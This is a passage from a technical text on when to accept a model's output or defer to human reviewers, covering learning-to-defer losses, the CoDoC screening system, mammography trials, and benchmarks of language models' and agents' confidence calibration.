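The calculations so far assume that a reviewer catches every error and never spoils a correct output, but real reviewers are less reliable. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* gives figures from Norway's breast-screening programme, where two radiologists score each image. For 23% of the cancers that screening found, only one of the two had given a positive score. When radiologists re-examined the images knowing who had cancer, they classified 20–30% of cancers as missed.

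### The two-sided rule

Let m be the probability that the model's output is correct, and r the probability that the result is correct after review. Accepting costs 20 × (1 − m) on average. Escalating costs 1 + 20 × (1 − r), because an error that the reviewer makes or overlooks costs as much as one the model makes. Accepting is no dearer when

20 × (1 − m) ≤ 1 + 20 × (1 − r), that is, when m ≥ r − 0.05.

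With a perfect reviewer, r = 1 and the threshold is again 0.95. Suppose instead that the model is right on 80% of a set of cases and the reviewer on 70%. Accepting the model's answer costs an average of 4 units per case and escalating costs 7, so review makes the result worse, even though 0.80 is far below the old threshold. Review would lower the cost only if the reviewer were right on more than 85% of these cases. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) writes the cost of deferring in the same general form, as a weight times the expert's error plus a fixed fee. In this example, the weight is 20 and the fee is 1.

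Score A from the first comparison accepts the easier half of 10,000 outputs and escalates the harder half, of which 81% are correct. Its total cost depends heavily on how well the reviewer does on that half:

| Reviewer's accuracy on the harder half | Total cost with score A |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6,000 |
| 95% | 11,000 |
| 90% | 16,000 |
| 86% | 20,000 |
| 80% | 26,000 |

At 86%, the policy leads to the same loss as accepting everything. Reviewing everything also stops being a safe baseline, because it leads to a loss of 30,000 units when the reviewer is right on 90% of all outputs.

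The operator has to know how accurate the model and the reviewer are on the same cases. A reviewer who is right on 90% of all outputs may be right on only 70% of those that the model scores at 0.80, if the inputs that are hard for the model are also hard for people. An operator who relies on the 90% figure will escalate these outputs, expecting to lose 3 units on each, but will lose 7. Equal errors in the two estimates, such as both being 10 points too high, don't change the decision. But the cutoff for m now depends on r, so the operator can no longer calibrate confidence only around a single value.

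The model's answer can help predict when the reviewer is wrong. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, medical experts diagnosed 162 of 200 cases correctly. They were wrong on 10 (6%) of the 158 cases where a language model tuned for diagnosis agreed with them, and on 28 (67%) of the 42 where it disagreed. The experts were more accurate than the model overall, so anyone choosing between the two by average accuracy would always have accepted the experts' diagnosis.

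### Learning to defer

Estimating r takes past cases for which the operator has both the right answer and the reviewer's own answer. Learning to defer uses such cases to train the model and the deferral rule together. The joint objective counts the model's error if the system keeps a case and the expert's error if it defers:

average of (1 − d) × [model wrong] + d × [expert wrong],

where d is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't, and each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true. Training the two together lets a model of limited capacity concentrate on the cases it will keep.

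This loss changes in jumps, so gradient-based training can't minimise it directly. Researchers replace it with a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. A softmax function turns the network's raw scores for all the answers, including "defer", into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss for each training case is

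−log(probability of the right answer) − [expert right] × log(probability of "defer").

With enough data and a flexible enough network, minimising this surrogate leads to the best decisions, a property called consistency. The system then defers exactly when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right, which is the two-sided rule without the fee.

An operator who wants to subtract a fee needs a numerical estimate of the expert's chance of being right, and Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that the softmax surrogate's estimate is unreliable. The surrogate gives the right answer a weight of 1 and "defer" an average weight of r, the expert's chance of being right. The best probability for "defer" is therefore r / (1 + r), and dividing that probability by one minus itself recovers r. The probability should never exceed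 1/2, its value for a perfect expert. But the softmax does not enforce that limit, and a "defer" probability of 0.6 translates into an expert accuracy of 150%.

Verma and Nalisnick trained such a system on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five categories and guessed on the rest. The system estimated the expert's accuracy at above 100% for 39.4% of the test images. Even after they capped the estimates at 100%, the expected calibration error was 7.58%, and the system showed no risk of expert error on many images where the expert could be wrong. Using the "defer" probability itself as the estimate was worse, with errors above 35% in two tests with a useful expert.

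Verma and Nalisnick fix this with one-vs-all training, in which the network separately estimates the probability that each category is right and the probability that the expert is right. A logistic function keeps each estimate between 0 and 1, so the expert's estimated accuracy can't exceed 100%. The calibration error fell to 3.01%, and they prove that the new loss is also consistent. However, the category probabilities no longer add up to 1, so only the highest one is usable as a confidence score. In tests on hate speech, galaxies and skin lesions, accuracy was at least as good as with the softmax.

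These experts were simulated, though. The skin-lesion expert was a second neural network that received details such as the patient's age along with the images, and it classified 74% of the images correctly. The 3% calibration error is also pooled across cases, while the two-sided rule requires r to be right among cases with the same model confidence.

Later work has also fixed the softmax. In *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, Mao (2025) describes an asymmetric version from 2023 that gives valid probabilities. Mao also notes that when the network can represent only a limited set of functions, training with either the 2020 or the 2022 loss can miss a perfect combination of model and deferral rule, even if the set contains one.

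### Choosing among several experts

With several reviewers, the system also has to choose who gets each case. The obvious extension of the softmax loss adds a "defer" option for each expert and rewards every option whose expert was right. With ten experts who are each right 90% of the time, these options have a total weight of 9 on average, against 1 for the right answer, so little of the training signal goes to the classifier. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, show that the classifier inherently underfits when there are several experts, whereas with one expert it underfits only under specific conditions. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning which expert to trust. Their method, PiCCE, uses the data to pick a confident and correct expert, which makes the task close to the single-expert problem. They prove that it can still recover each expert's accuracy.

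*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) avoids joint training by using conformal prediction, which gives each input a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set contains one answer, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it chooses an expert based on which answers each expert has confused in the past. Adding an expert requires only a record of that person's answers. But the decision to defer depends on the model alone, so the system can pass a case to people who would do worse on it than the model.

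### CoDoC in breast and tuberculosis screening

Hospitals often can't retrain a diagnostic model because regulators or the manufacturer require it to stay as it is. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system developed by Google and DeepMind researchers that works with such a model without changing it. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the paper in July 2023.

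CoDoC receives only the model's confidence score. It uses past cases with a known diagnosis and the clinicians' original decision to estimate whether the model or the clinicians do better at each score, and it defers to the clinicians where they do better. The user chooses how to weigh missed disease against false alarms. Cancers are rare in screening data, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. The score needn't be calibrated, because CoDoC learns from the data how well the model and the clinicians each do at a given score. Clinicians read deferred images without the AI, as they did in the past cases.

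The table compares how the policies perform on past mammograms. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the policy clears.

| Data | Policy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 25,856 women | model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| | two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| | CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
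| | CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| US, 7,074 examinations | model alone | 86.7% | 70.0% |
| | one reader | 96.7% | 84.5% |
| | CoDoC | 96.7% | 90.9% |

In the UK data, the setting for fewer false alarms beat double reading on both measures, with 0.7 human reads per woman instead of 2.1. False alarms fell from 3.9% to 3.1% of women without cancer, a reduction of about a fifth, although Google DeepMind (2023) reports 25%. The case for the other setting is weaker. It would have found about 14 more of the 414 cancers than double reading but recalled about 250 more healthy women. Dvijotham and colleagues count its specificity as no worse than double reading's because they allow a margin of 5 percentage points, which is generous when over 98% of the women are healthy.

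In the US data, the model was much worse than the radiologists, yet combining them raised specificity by 6.4 points and halved the radiologists' reading. So a reviewer who is better on average can still be the wrong choice at some model scores. The sensitivity figures are less certain because the test set contained only about 30 cancers, and missing one lowers sensitivity from 100% to 96.7%.

The tuberculosis test used five commercial products and chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka. For three products, CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points, but a radiologist had to read the X-rays of one in every three or four people. Avoiding one false alarm took at least five reads with one product and at least 15 with another, so the gain could disappear once the cost of reads is counted.

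CoDoC brought no gain for the two most accurate products. To test whether any rule based on confidence could have helped, the researchers allowed up to ten score ranges for deferral and fitted them to the test data itself, but the improvement was still negligible. This limit applies only to rules that use the score alone. *Can artificial intelligence (AI) be used to accurately detect tuberculosis* (2020) found that all five products did worse on older people and on people with a history of tuberculosis. A rule that also used age or medical history might identify cases worth deferring, provided that radiologists do better on those cases than the products do.

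In the UK results, CoDoC also deferred more often for women over 70, although it used only the model's score and had no access to age. The model raised more false alarms than the readers did in this group. Deferring recovered much of the lost specificity, but CoDoC's specificity for these women stayed below the readers'.

### Prospective screening trials

All of CoDoC's results come from simulations on past cases. Later trials on women attending screening have tested simpler rules, which route cases by the AI's risk score without estimating the readers' accuracy.

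The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, applied two strategies to the mammograms of 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024. Under the first, two radiologists read every examination. Under the second, examinations that the AI rated low-risk counted as normal without any human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The second strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to the abstract reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the AI, reports in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* that detection also rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women and recalls from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about 31 more cancers and 220 more recalls. The extra detections must come from how radiologists read the remaining examinations, since leaving examinations unread can't find cancers.

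In MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, at least one radiologist read every examination. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the AI sent low-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and also helped them spot suspicious areas. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that AI-supported screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under standard double reading. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, and the AI-supported group required 44.3% less reading. Both trials support using AI scores to allocate radiologists' time. Neither tests whether comparing the model with the reader at each score, as CoDoC does, works better than a plain risk threshold.

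### When the reviewer sees the confidence

In many workflows, a person sees the model's output and confidence and decides whether to rely on them. The person can accept a wrong output or reject a correct one. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases. They overruled many of the AI's mistaken recalls, but also some correct ones.

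*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that a perfectly calibrated score can mislead even a rational person. Suppose a clerk forms an opinion of each output and then sees the model's confidence. The clerk can accept the output or, for 1 unit, send it to a specialist who is always right.

| Model's confidence | Clerk's own confidence | Outputs | Correct |
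|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | high | 900 | 100% |
| 0.98 | low | 100 | 80% |
| 0.97 | high | 500 | 97% |
| 0.97 | low | 500 | 97% |

The model is calibrated, since 980 of the 1,000 outputs with a confidence of 0.98 are correct, as are 970 of the 1,000 at 0.97. The clerk's confidence is also informative, because 98.9% of the outputs the clerk feels sure about are correct, compared with 94.2% of the others. A model confidence of 0.97 already reflects whatever made the clerk doubtful, but a confidence of 0.98 does not.

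The best policy sends only the 100 doubtful outputs with confidence 0.98 to the specialist and costs 700 units. To follow it, the clerk would have to accept a doubtful output at 0.97 and reject one at 0.98. Someone who trusts an output more when the model's confidence is higher would never do that. The best policy such a person could follow sends all 600 doubtful outputs to the specialist and costs 900 units.

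The researchers prove that infinitely many situations like this exist. Some arise even when the model's confidence is exactly right given all of its input, because the person may have other information.

They propose a property they call human alignment. A model's confidence is aligned with a person's if the chance of a correct output never falls when one confidence rises and the other rises or stays the same. The scores in the table fail this condition, because among outputs the person doubts, accuracy drops from 97% to 80% as the model's confidence rises. With perfect alignment, a person who trusts higher numbers more can always reach the best policy. If accuracy falls by at most α in any such comparison, the loss is at most 29.5α units per output at the costs used here. This guarantee is loose, since it allows a loss of up to 0.59 units per output when accuracy falls by up to 2 percentage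 points.

Multicalibration ensures alignment when each level of the person's confidence is a group. If a score of 0.97 means 97% correct at every level of the clerk's confidence, and likewise for every other score, accuracy can't fall as the score rises. In the example, the correction lowers the 100 doubtful outputs from 0.98 to 0.80 and raises the other 900 to 1.00. A threshold of 0.95 on the new score then gives the best policy, at 700 units. These groups don't overlap, so the operator can apply histogram binning within each level instead of a patching algorithm.

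The system has to ask for the person's confidence before it shows its own, which takes time. The corrected score already includes the person's doubt, so a clerk who gives that doubt extra weight would send the outputs scored 0.97 to the specialist unnecessarily. The operator might do better to apply the threshold automatically.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested the theory on 15,063 judgements by 471 people, who stated their confidence before and after seeing an AI's. The tasks were to date paintings, detect sarcasm, recognise cities and guess whether someone earned over $50,000 a year. People raised their confidence more when the AI's was higher, whatever their initial confidence, as the theory assumes. Seeing the AI's confidence improved their ranking of cases on all four tasks, but they outperformed the AI alone only on cities, the task with the best alignment. On paintings, the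 AUROC was 0.727 for people alone, 0.820 for people with the AI's help and 0.867 for the AI alone.

This is weak evidence that alignment caused the difference, since the four tasks differ in many other ways. Each task also had only about 32 distinct items, spread over up to 24 combinations of human and AI confidence, so one odd painting could look like a failure of alignment. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez called for an experiment that varies alignment within a single task. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) takes up the question and reports that alignment does affect how useful AI assistance is.

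In another experiment, reported in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), novices practised with an AI that was about 94% accurate and displayed its predictions in one of three ways, then took a test without it. The best-calibrated display was not necessarily the best for learning, so the best score for a decision may not be the best for training the person who makes it. This matters for alignment, which relies on the reviewer's own confidence being informative.

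Hospitals are also trying displays that warn when the AI is unreliable. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on one for mammograms, intended to stop radiologists from following the AI uncritically. Sensitivity was 93%, and 94.6% of negative results were correct. In ordinary screening, fewer than 1% of women have cancer, so calling every mammogram negative would be right more than 99% of the time. The test cases must therefore have included far more cancers than usual. Neither figure measures whether radiologists followed wrong advice less often.

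### Reviewer load

A reviewer's accuracy may also depend on how many cases the system sends, but there is little direct evidence for this. The Norwegian paper mentions reading volume only as a possible influence on radiologists' performance. In the Spanish and Swedish trials, detection rose while workload fell, but the radiologists also had AI support, so the effect of the lighter workload is unknown.

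Even a moderate effect would change the policy. Suppose reviewers are right on 98% of score A's harder outputs when they receive 2,000 of them, but on only 90% when they receive all 5,000. Escalating all 5,000 brings the total cost to 16,000 units, while escalating 2,000 at random and accepting the other 3,000 brings it to 15,200. Yet the two-sided rule with r = 0.90 would escalate every case, because a review costs 3 units on average and accepting costs 3.8. The rule doesn't account for how each extra case makes the other reviews less accurate.

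*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies deferral from language models to congested experts. The system learns accuracies from human feedback that arrives late and covers only some cases. The paper evaluates the system by the regret of its deferral decisions, not by calibration error. An operator can measure the effect of load more directly by adding cases with known answers to the review queue at quiet and busy times. About 200 such cases at each load would be enough to distinguish 98% accuracy from 90%.

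## What is known about language models' confidence

A language model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is badly calibrated, or the reverse, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). Many recent studies ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, and the figures below refer to stated confidence unless the text names another source.

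### Overconfidence and difficulty

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, following a preregistered analysis plan. Average confidence was 88%, and 79% of the answers were correct. This 9-point gap measures only mean calibration and depends heavily on the mix of questions. The table gives average confidence and accuracy for two of the models.

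| Task | Claude Sonnet 4, confidence | Accuracy | GPT-o3, confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science trivia | 92% | 97% | 83% | 98% |
| Reading comprehension | 83% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| True-or-false trivia | 92% | 84% | 83% | 86% |
| Logic puzzles | 71% | 45% | 82% | 97% |
| Checking a supplied answer | 96% | 52% | 54% | 52% |

Claude Sonnet 4's confidence was 16 points too low on reading and 44 points too high when it checked supplied answers, about half of which were deliberately wrong. Accepting GPT-o3's reading answers without review would cost about 0.5 units each, half as much as reviewing them, but its average confidence in them is far below 0.95.

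These tasks differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built a test called LifeEval that varies only difficulty. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has reached, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability for each guess. For guesses within 1 year, average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, average confidence was 80.5%, but the true probability was 92.0%. Psychologists have long observed this pattern of overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on easy ones in people, and call it the hard–easy effect.

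Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence rises with difficulty. A coefficient of 0 means a model is equally overconfident at every difficulty, and 1 means its confidence does not change with difficulty. The average was 0.17 for five reasoning models and 0.73 for six chat models, and Claude Haiku 3 was at almost exactly 1. Some models had probably seen the life tables in training, but the effect remained in answers that showed no signs of this. For three of the reasoning models, only 35 to 45 such answers were left.

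On the logit scale, the averages for 1 and 20 years give a slope of about 2.3, so average confidence changes too little between hard and easy questions. The slope compares averages for whole groups of questions, so it can't be used to correct individual scores, which may still be too extreme within one level of difficulty. Difficulty therefore acts like a hidden group, because confidence can remain too high on hard cases and too low on easy ones after pooled recalibration.

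### Accuracy and calibration in ConfidenceBench

In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. Their main measure is the Brier score, the average squared error of the confidence. The table also shows the Brier score each model would get if it gave its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

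| Respondent | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of a constant | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

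The researchers conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is not the best calibrated. Brier scores support this only weakly, because Claude Opus 4.6 leads only beyond the third decimal place, a smaller gap than the variation between runs. The Brier score also mixes calibration with discrimination. GPT-5 Standard has a slightly lower expected calibration error than the other models, and the volunteer's is lower still. A smoothed version of that error separates Opus (0.059) from Gemini (0.115) more clearly.

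Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence. But any model with an accuracy between 25% and 75% would also score worse than 0.1875 if it stated that accuracy every time. It is fairer to compare each model's score with the one it would get by always stating its own accuracy, and Flash-Lite did much worse than that.

These pooled numbers don't give an intercept or slope, or show which model would be cheapest at a threshold of 0.95. The results by question type do show where models were overconfident or underconfident. On questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a Madrid kiosk on a certain day, the better models stated about 25% confidence but were right more often than that. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books.

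Newer models still differ in how closely their confidence matches their accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked several of them questions about charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both answered 97.1% correctly, but average confidence was 97.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 89.3% for Claude Fable 5. An operator who switched between them and kept the same confidence threshold could therefore see a very different number of answers sent for review. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 97.8% confidence but answered 84.3% correctly. The quiz had only 34 underlying questions.

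### Results by task and language

Pooled calibration figures for language models often hide errors in opposite directions. In one small example, the 2026 guide *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* reports a calibration error of 0.073 over 1,065 items, but an average of 0.143 when each type of decision is measured separately. Confidence was 5 points too low on the most common type and 22 points too high on choices among 11 or more options.

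The split is more extreme in content moderation. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B flagged too much content as harmful, and the calibration error of its token probabilities was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. As with the chest X-rays, an operator can't set separate thresholds for the two groups, because telling them apart is the model's task. But the operator can check the model's "harmful" and "harmless" verdicts separately, since each verdict is known before anyone reviews the item.

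A model's calibration and its ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones can both vary by language. For one model in *Beyond the Final Layer*, calibration error was 27% in languages with little training text and 17% in those with plenty, while AUROC, which measures ranking, was 0.60 and 0.78 respectively. Correcting the scores by language would address only the difference in calibration. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites earlier work in which calibration examples in several languages only partially reduced the errors.

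A model can give the same answer repeatedly and still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) asked Claude models 48 difficult science questions ten times each. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, with at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, but 36% of those highly consistent answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The sample is small, but it shows that one model can be more consistent than another without being more reliable.

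The way models state confidence also affects threshold policies. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) finds that models use a few round numbers, which leaves most of the scale nearly empty. In the study by Michael and colleagues, chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their LifeEval responses. If many outputs score exactly 0.95, raising the threshold to 0.96 sends all of them to review.

### Confidence in an answer and confidence in the model

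A language model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes two kinds of calibration. Response calibration compares the model's confidence with the correctness of a single answer. Capability calibration compares it with the model's expected accuracy on the question, which is the share of correct answers it would give over many attempts.

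Let μ be the expected accuracy on one question, s the confidence assigned to it, and Y the correctness of a single answer. Then

average (s − Y)² = (s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ).

The first term on the right is the capability error. The second term comes from variation among the model's answers, and a score that is the same for every answer cannot remove it.

Response confidence is the right target for reviewing a finished answer. Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right 96 times. A perfect capability score is 0.96 for every answer, so the operator accepts them all and loses 80 units on the four errors. A score based on each answer might identify those four, and reviewing only them would reduce the loss to 4 units.

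Routing a question before any answer exists requires capability confidence. A system needs to estimate how likely a small model is to succeed before choosing between it and a larger one, or before deciding how many attempts to make. If the model answers a question correctly 30% of the time (μ = 0.3), the chance of at least one correct answer in four independent attempts is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. A prediction based only on whether one sampled answer was correct would be either 0% or 100%. Yang and colleagues tested such predictions for Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. Predictions based on perfect knowledge of whether one response was correct had a squared error that rose from 0.054 for one attempt to 0.154 for 64. A probe trained to predict expected accuracy had an error of 0.013 for 64 attempts.

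A model's stated chance of answering correctly can be accurate in one domain and inaccurate in another. For gpt-oss-20b, the capability error was 0.019 on mathematics problems and 0.189 on obscure facts. Isotonic regression brought both to about 0.022, so most of the difference was correctable.

### A forecast for open mathematical problems

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, give enough detail to derive a calibration curve. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, with a forecast for each. It then worked on them for about three weeks. It solved nine of the 87 that remained after exclusions, with proofs checked in the formal language Lean.

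| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

A fit to these bands gives a calibration intercept of about −2.8, which divides the forecast odds by about 16, so the forecasts were clearly much too high. The slope is about 1.5, but with nine successes its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 2.7, which is too wide to show whether the spread of the forecasts is also wrong. Part of the overestimate probably arose because the model chose problems with high forecasts, which favours the ones it overrates.

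The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. The 17 problems with forecasts of at least 0.75 included four of the nine successes. It would make sense for a mathematician with a limited computing budget to try those 17 first, but not to expect solutions to three-quarters of them.

### When the model decides whether to answer

The operator set the thresholds discussed so far, but a model that may say "I don't know" applies its own. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence drives a model's decision to abstain. They turned 1,000 factual questions from the SimpleQA test (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*) into multiple-choice questions.

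GPT-4o answered 63.7% of questions correctly when it had to choose an option. The researchers then let it abstain and warned it that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. It answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on 56.6%. Its earlier confidence, taken from recalibrated token probabilities, predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, and around that point it shifted gradually from abstaining to answering as confidence rose.

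To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers turned to another model, Gemma 3 27B. They found a direction in its internal activations that separated high-confidence from low-confidence answers, then pushed the activations along it. The model abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time under the strongest push towards high confidence. About two-thirds of the effect came from shifting confidence between the answers and the abstention option, and about a quarter from a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision.

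This is good evidence that models use confidence, but using it doesn't make their decisions safe. Only 69.1% of the answers GPT-4o chose to give were correct, so accepting them would result in an average loss of about 6 units per answer. Assuming its underlying answers were the same as before, it gave 47% of its correct answers and 37% of its wrong ones. This separates correct from wrong answers only weakly, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.55, whereas its recalibrated token probabilities had reached 0.90 on a separate set of questions. The misleading warning may partly explain this, since the model may have abstained because it suspected that every option was wrong.

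Stating a threshold in the prompt doesn't solve the problem. When Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below a given threshold, it abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it didn't apply the threshold literally. When its confidence was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a stated threshold of 46%. Their fitted rule implies that at a stated threshold of 95%, it would abstain about 60% of the time even if its confidence was 100%.

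The internal threshold also varies with the prompt and the model. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4o attempted all but 1% of the original open-ended SimpleQA questions, although only 38% of its answers were correct. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) reports that the implicit escalation thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differ by 38 percentage points. Telling models the costs and having them reason at length brought their decisions close to the best possible, and fine-tuning improved them further. Both results come from yes-or-no prediction tasks with known costs.

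An operator therefore has to check a model's abstentions by measuring how often its given and withheld answers are wrong. At the costs used here, the error rate should be at most 5% among the answers the model gives and at least 5% among those it withholds. To check the second condition, the operator has to make the model answer a sample of the questions it declined, and separate refusals due to doubt from those due to policy, a distinction that Ravikumar (2026) draws in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*. In ConfidenceBench, for example, most refusals on the questions about exact words from books concerned copyright, so they were not evidence of what the model knew.

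### Learned abstention and a calibrated threshold

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared ways of deciding when one model, Qwen3-14B, should abstain. At a threshold τ, a correct answer earns 1 − τ points, a wrong one loses τ, and abstaining earns zero, so under Chow's rule the model should answer only when its probability of being correct exceeds τ. They used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 and averaged the results.

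One approach used reinforcement learning to train the model to answer or abstain. Another left the model unchanged, asked it whether its answer was true, recalibrated the probability it gave to "True", and applied the threshold to the recalibrated probability. A third trained a separate selector on 8,000 graded answers to predict correctness, then recalibrated its predictions in the same way. The first three results columns are for TriviaQA, which was used for training and calibration. The last is for NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions.

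| Method | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Average score | Average score on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best version trained to abstain | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Calibrated threshold | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Learned selector with calibrated threshold | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions with fewer errors because it ranked answers better (AUROC 0.852 against 0.779). Training the model to abstain did worse on average than the plain calibrated threshold, and its results varied between runs. One difficulty is that this training compares several responses to the same question. If all of them are answers rather than abstentions, a higher threshold lowers every score equally and the comparison doesn't change. The experiment covers one model and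 a small training budget, so it doesn't show that learned abstention must fail.

On NQ-Open, none of the methods scored better than never answering. At a threshold of 0.85, 34% of the answers the selector released were wrong according to automatic grading, more than twice the 15% that the threshold allows. The selector's ranking had improved on NQ-Open too, but the selector had been calibrated on TriviaQA. Some of the apparent errors were grading mistakes. After a partial human review, the selector's average score rose to −0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. Validating outcomes therefore requires both reliable labels and cases from the right population.

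### Twenty steps at 99%

When an agent carries out a task in many steps, high confidence in each step doesn't imply high confidence in the whole task. If a task needs 20 correct steps, and each independently has a 99% chance of being correct, the task succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Every step passes a threshold of 0.95, but accepting the finished task leads to an average loss of 3.6 units. For the task to have a 95% chance of success, each step would need about a 99.74% chance of being correct.

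If errors at different steps aren't independent, the same step probabilities are compatible with a task success rate anywhere from 80%, if no run has more than one error, to 99%, if the errors always fall in the same runs. Calibrating the confidence at each step therefore isn't enough to determine how often the whole task succeeds. Agents can also notice and repair a mistake, or take 20 reasonable steps towards the wrong goal. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore defines confidence at each step as the probability that the whole task will eventually succeed, given everything that has happened so far. It also notes that several actions may be right at any one step, so only the final outcome gives a clear label.

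Measured against that target, agents are far too confident. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that halfway through long tasks, agents had an average confidence of 77% but a success rate of 31%. The calibration error of 0.46 equals the difference between these averages, so confidence must have been too high in practically every confidence band. Confidence at the final step was better calibrated but still much too high. Early confidence also predicted failure poorly, which limits how much work an operator can save by stopping runs that would fail.

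Later estimates may not always be better. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents for their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than an ordinary review of the finished work, though the difference wasn't always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration.

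Some models can overestimate the quality of their work while others underestimate it. In *AgentTime* (2026), agents estimated the share of hidden tests that their finished programs would pass. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated consistently, while Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated, typically by more than 10 points. On one program, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both correctly judged that the work had gone badly and estimated about 70%, but the actual scores were 7% and 14.5%. Converting these score estimates into a probability that the work is acceptable takes a further calibration step.

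### When agents ask a person

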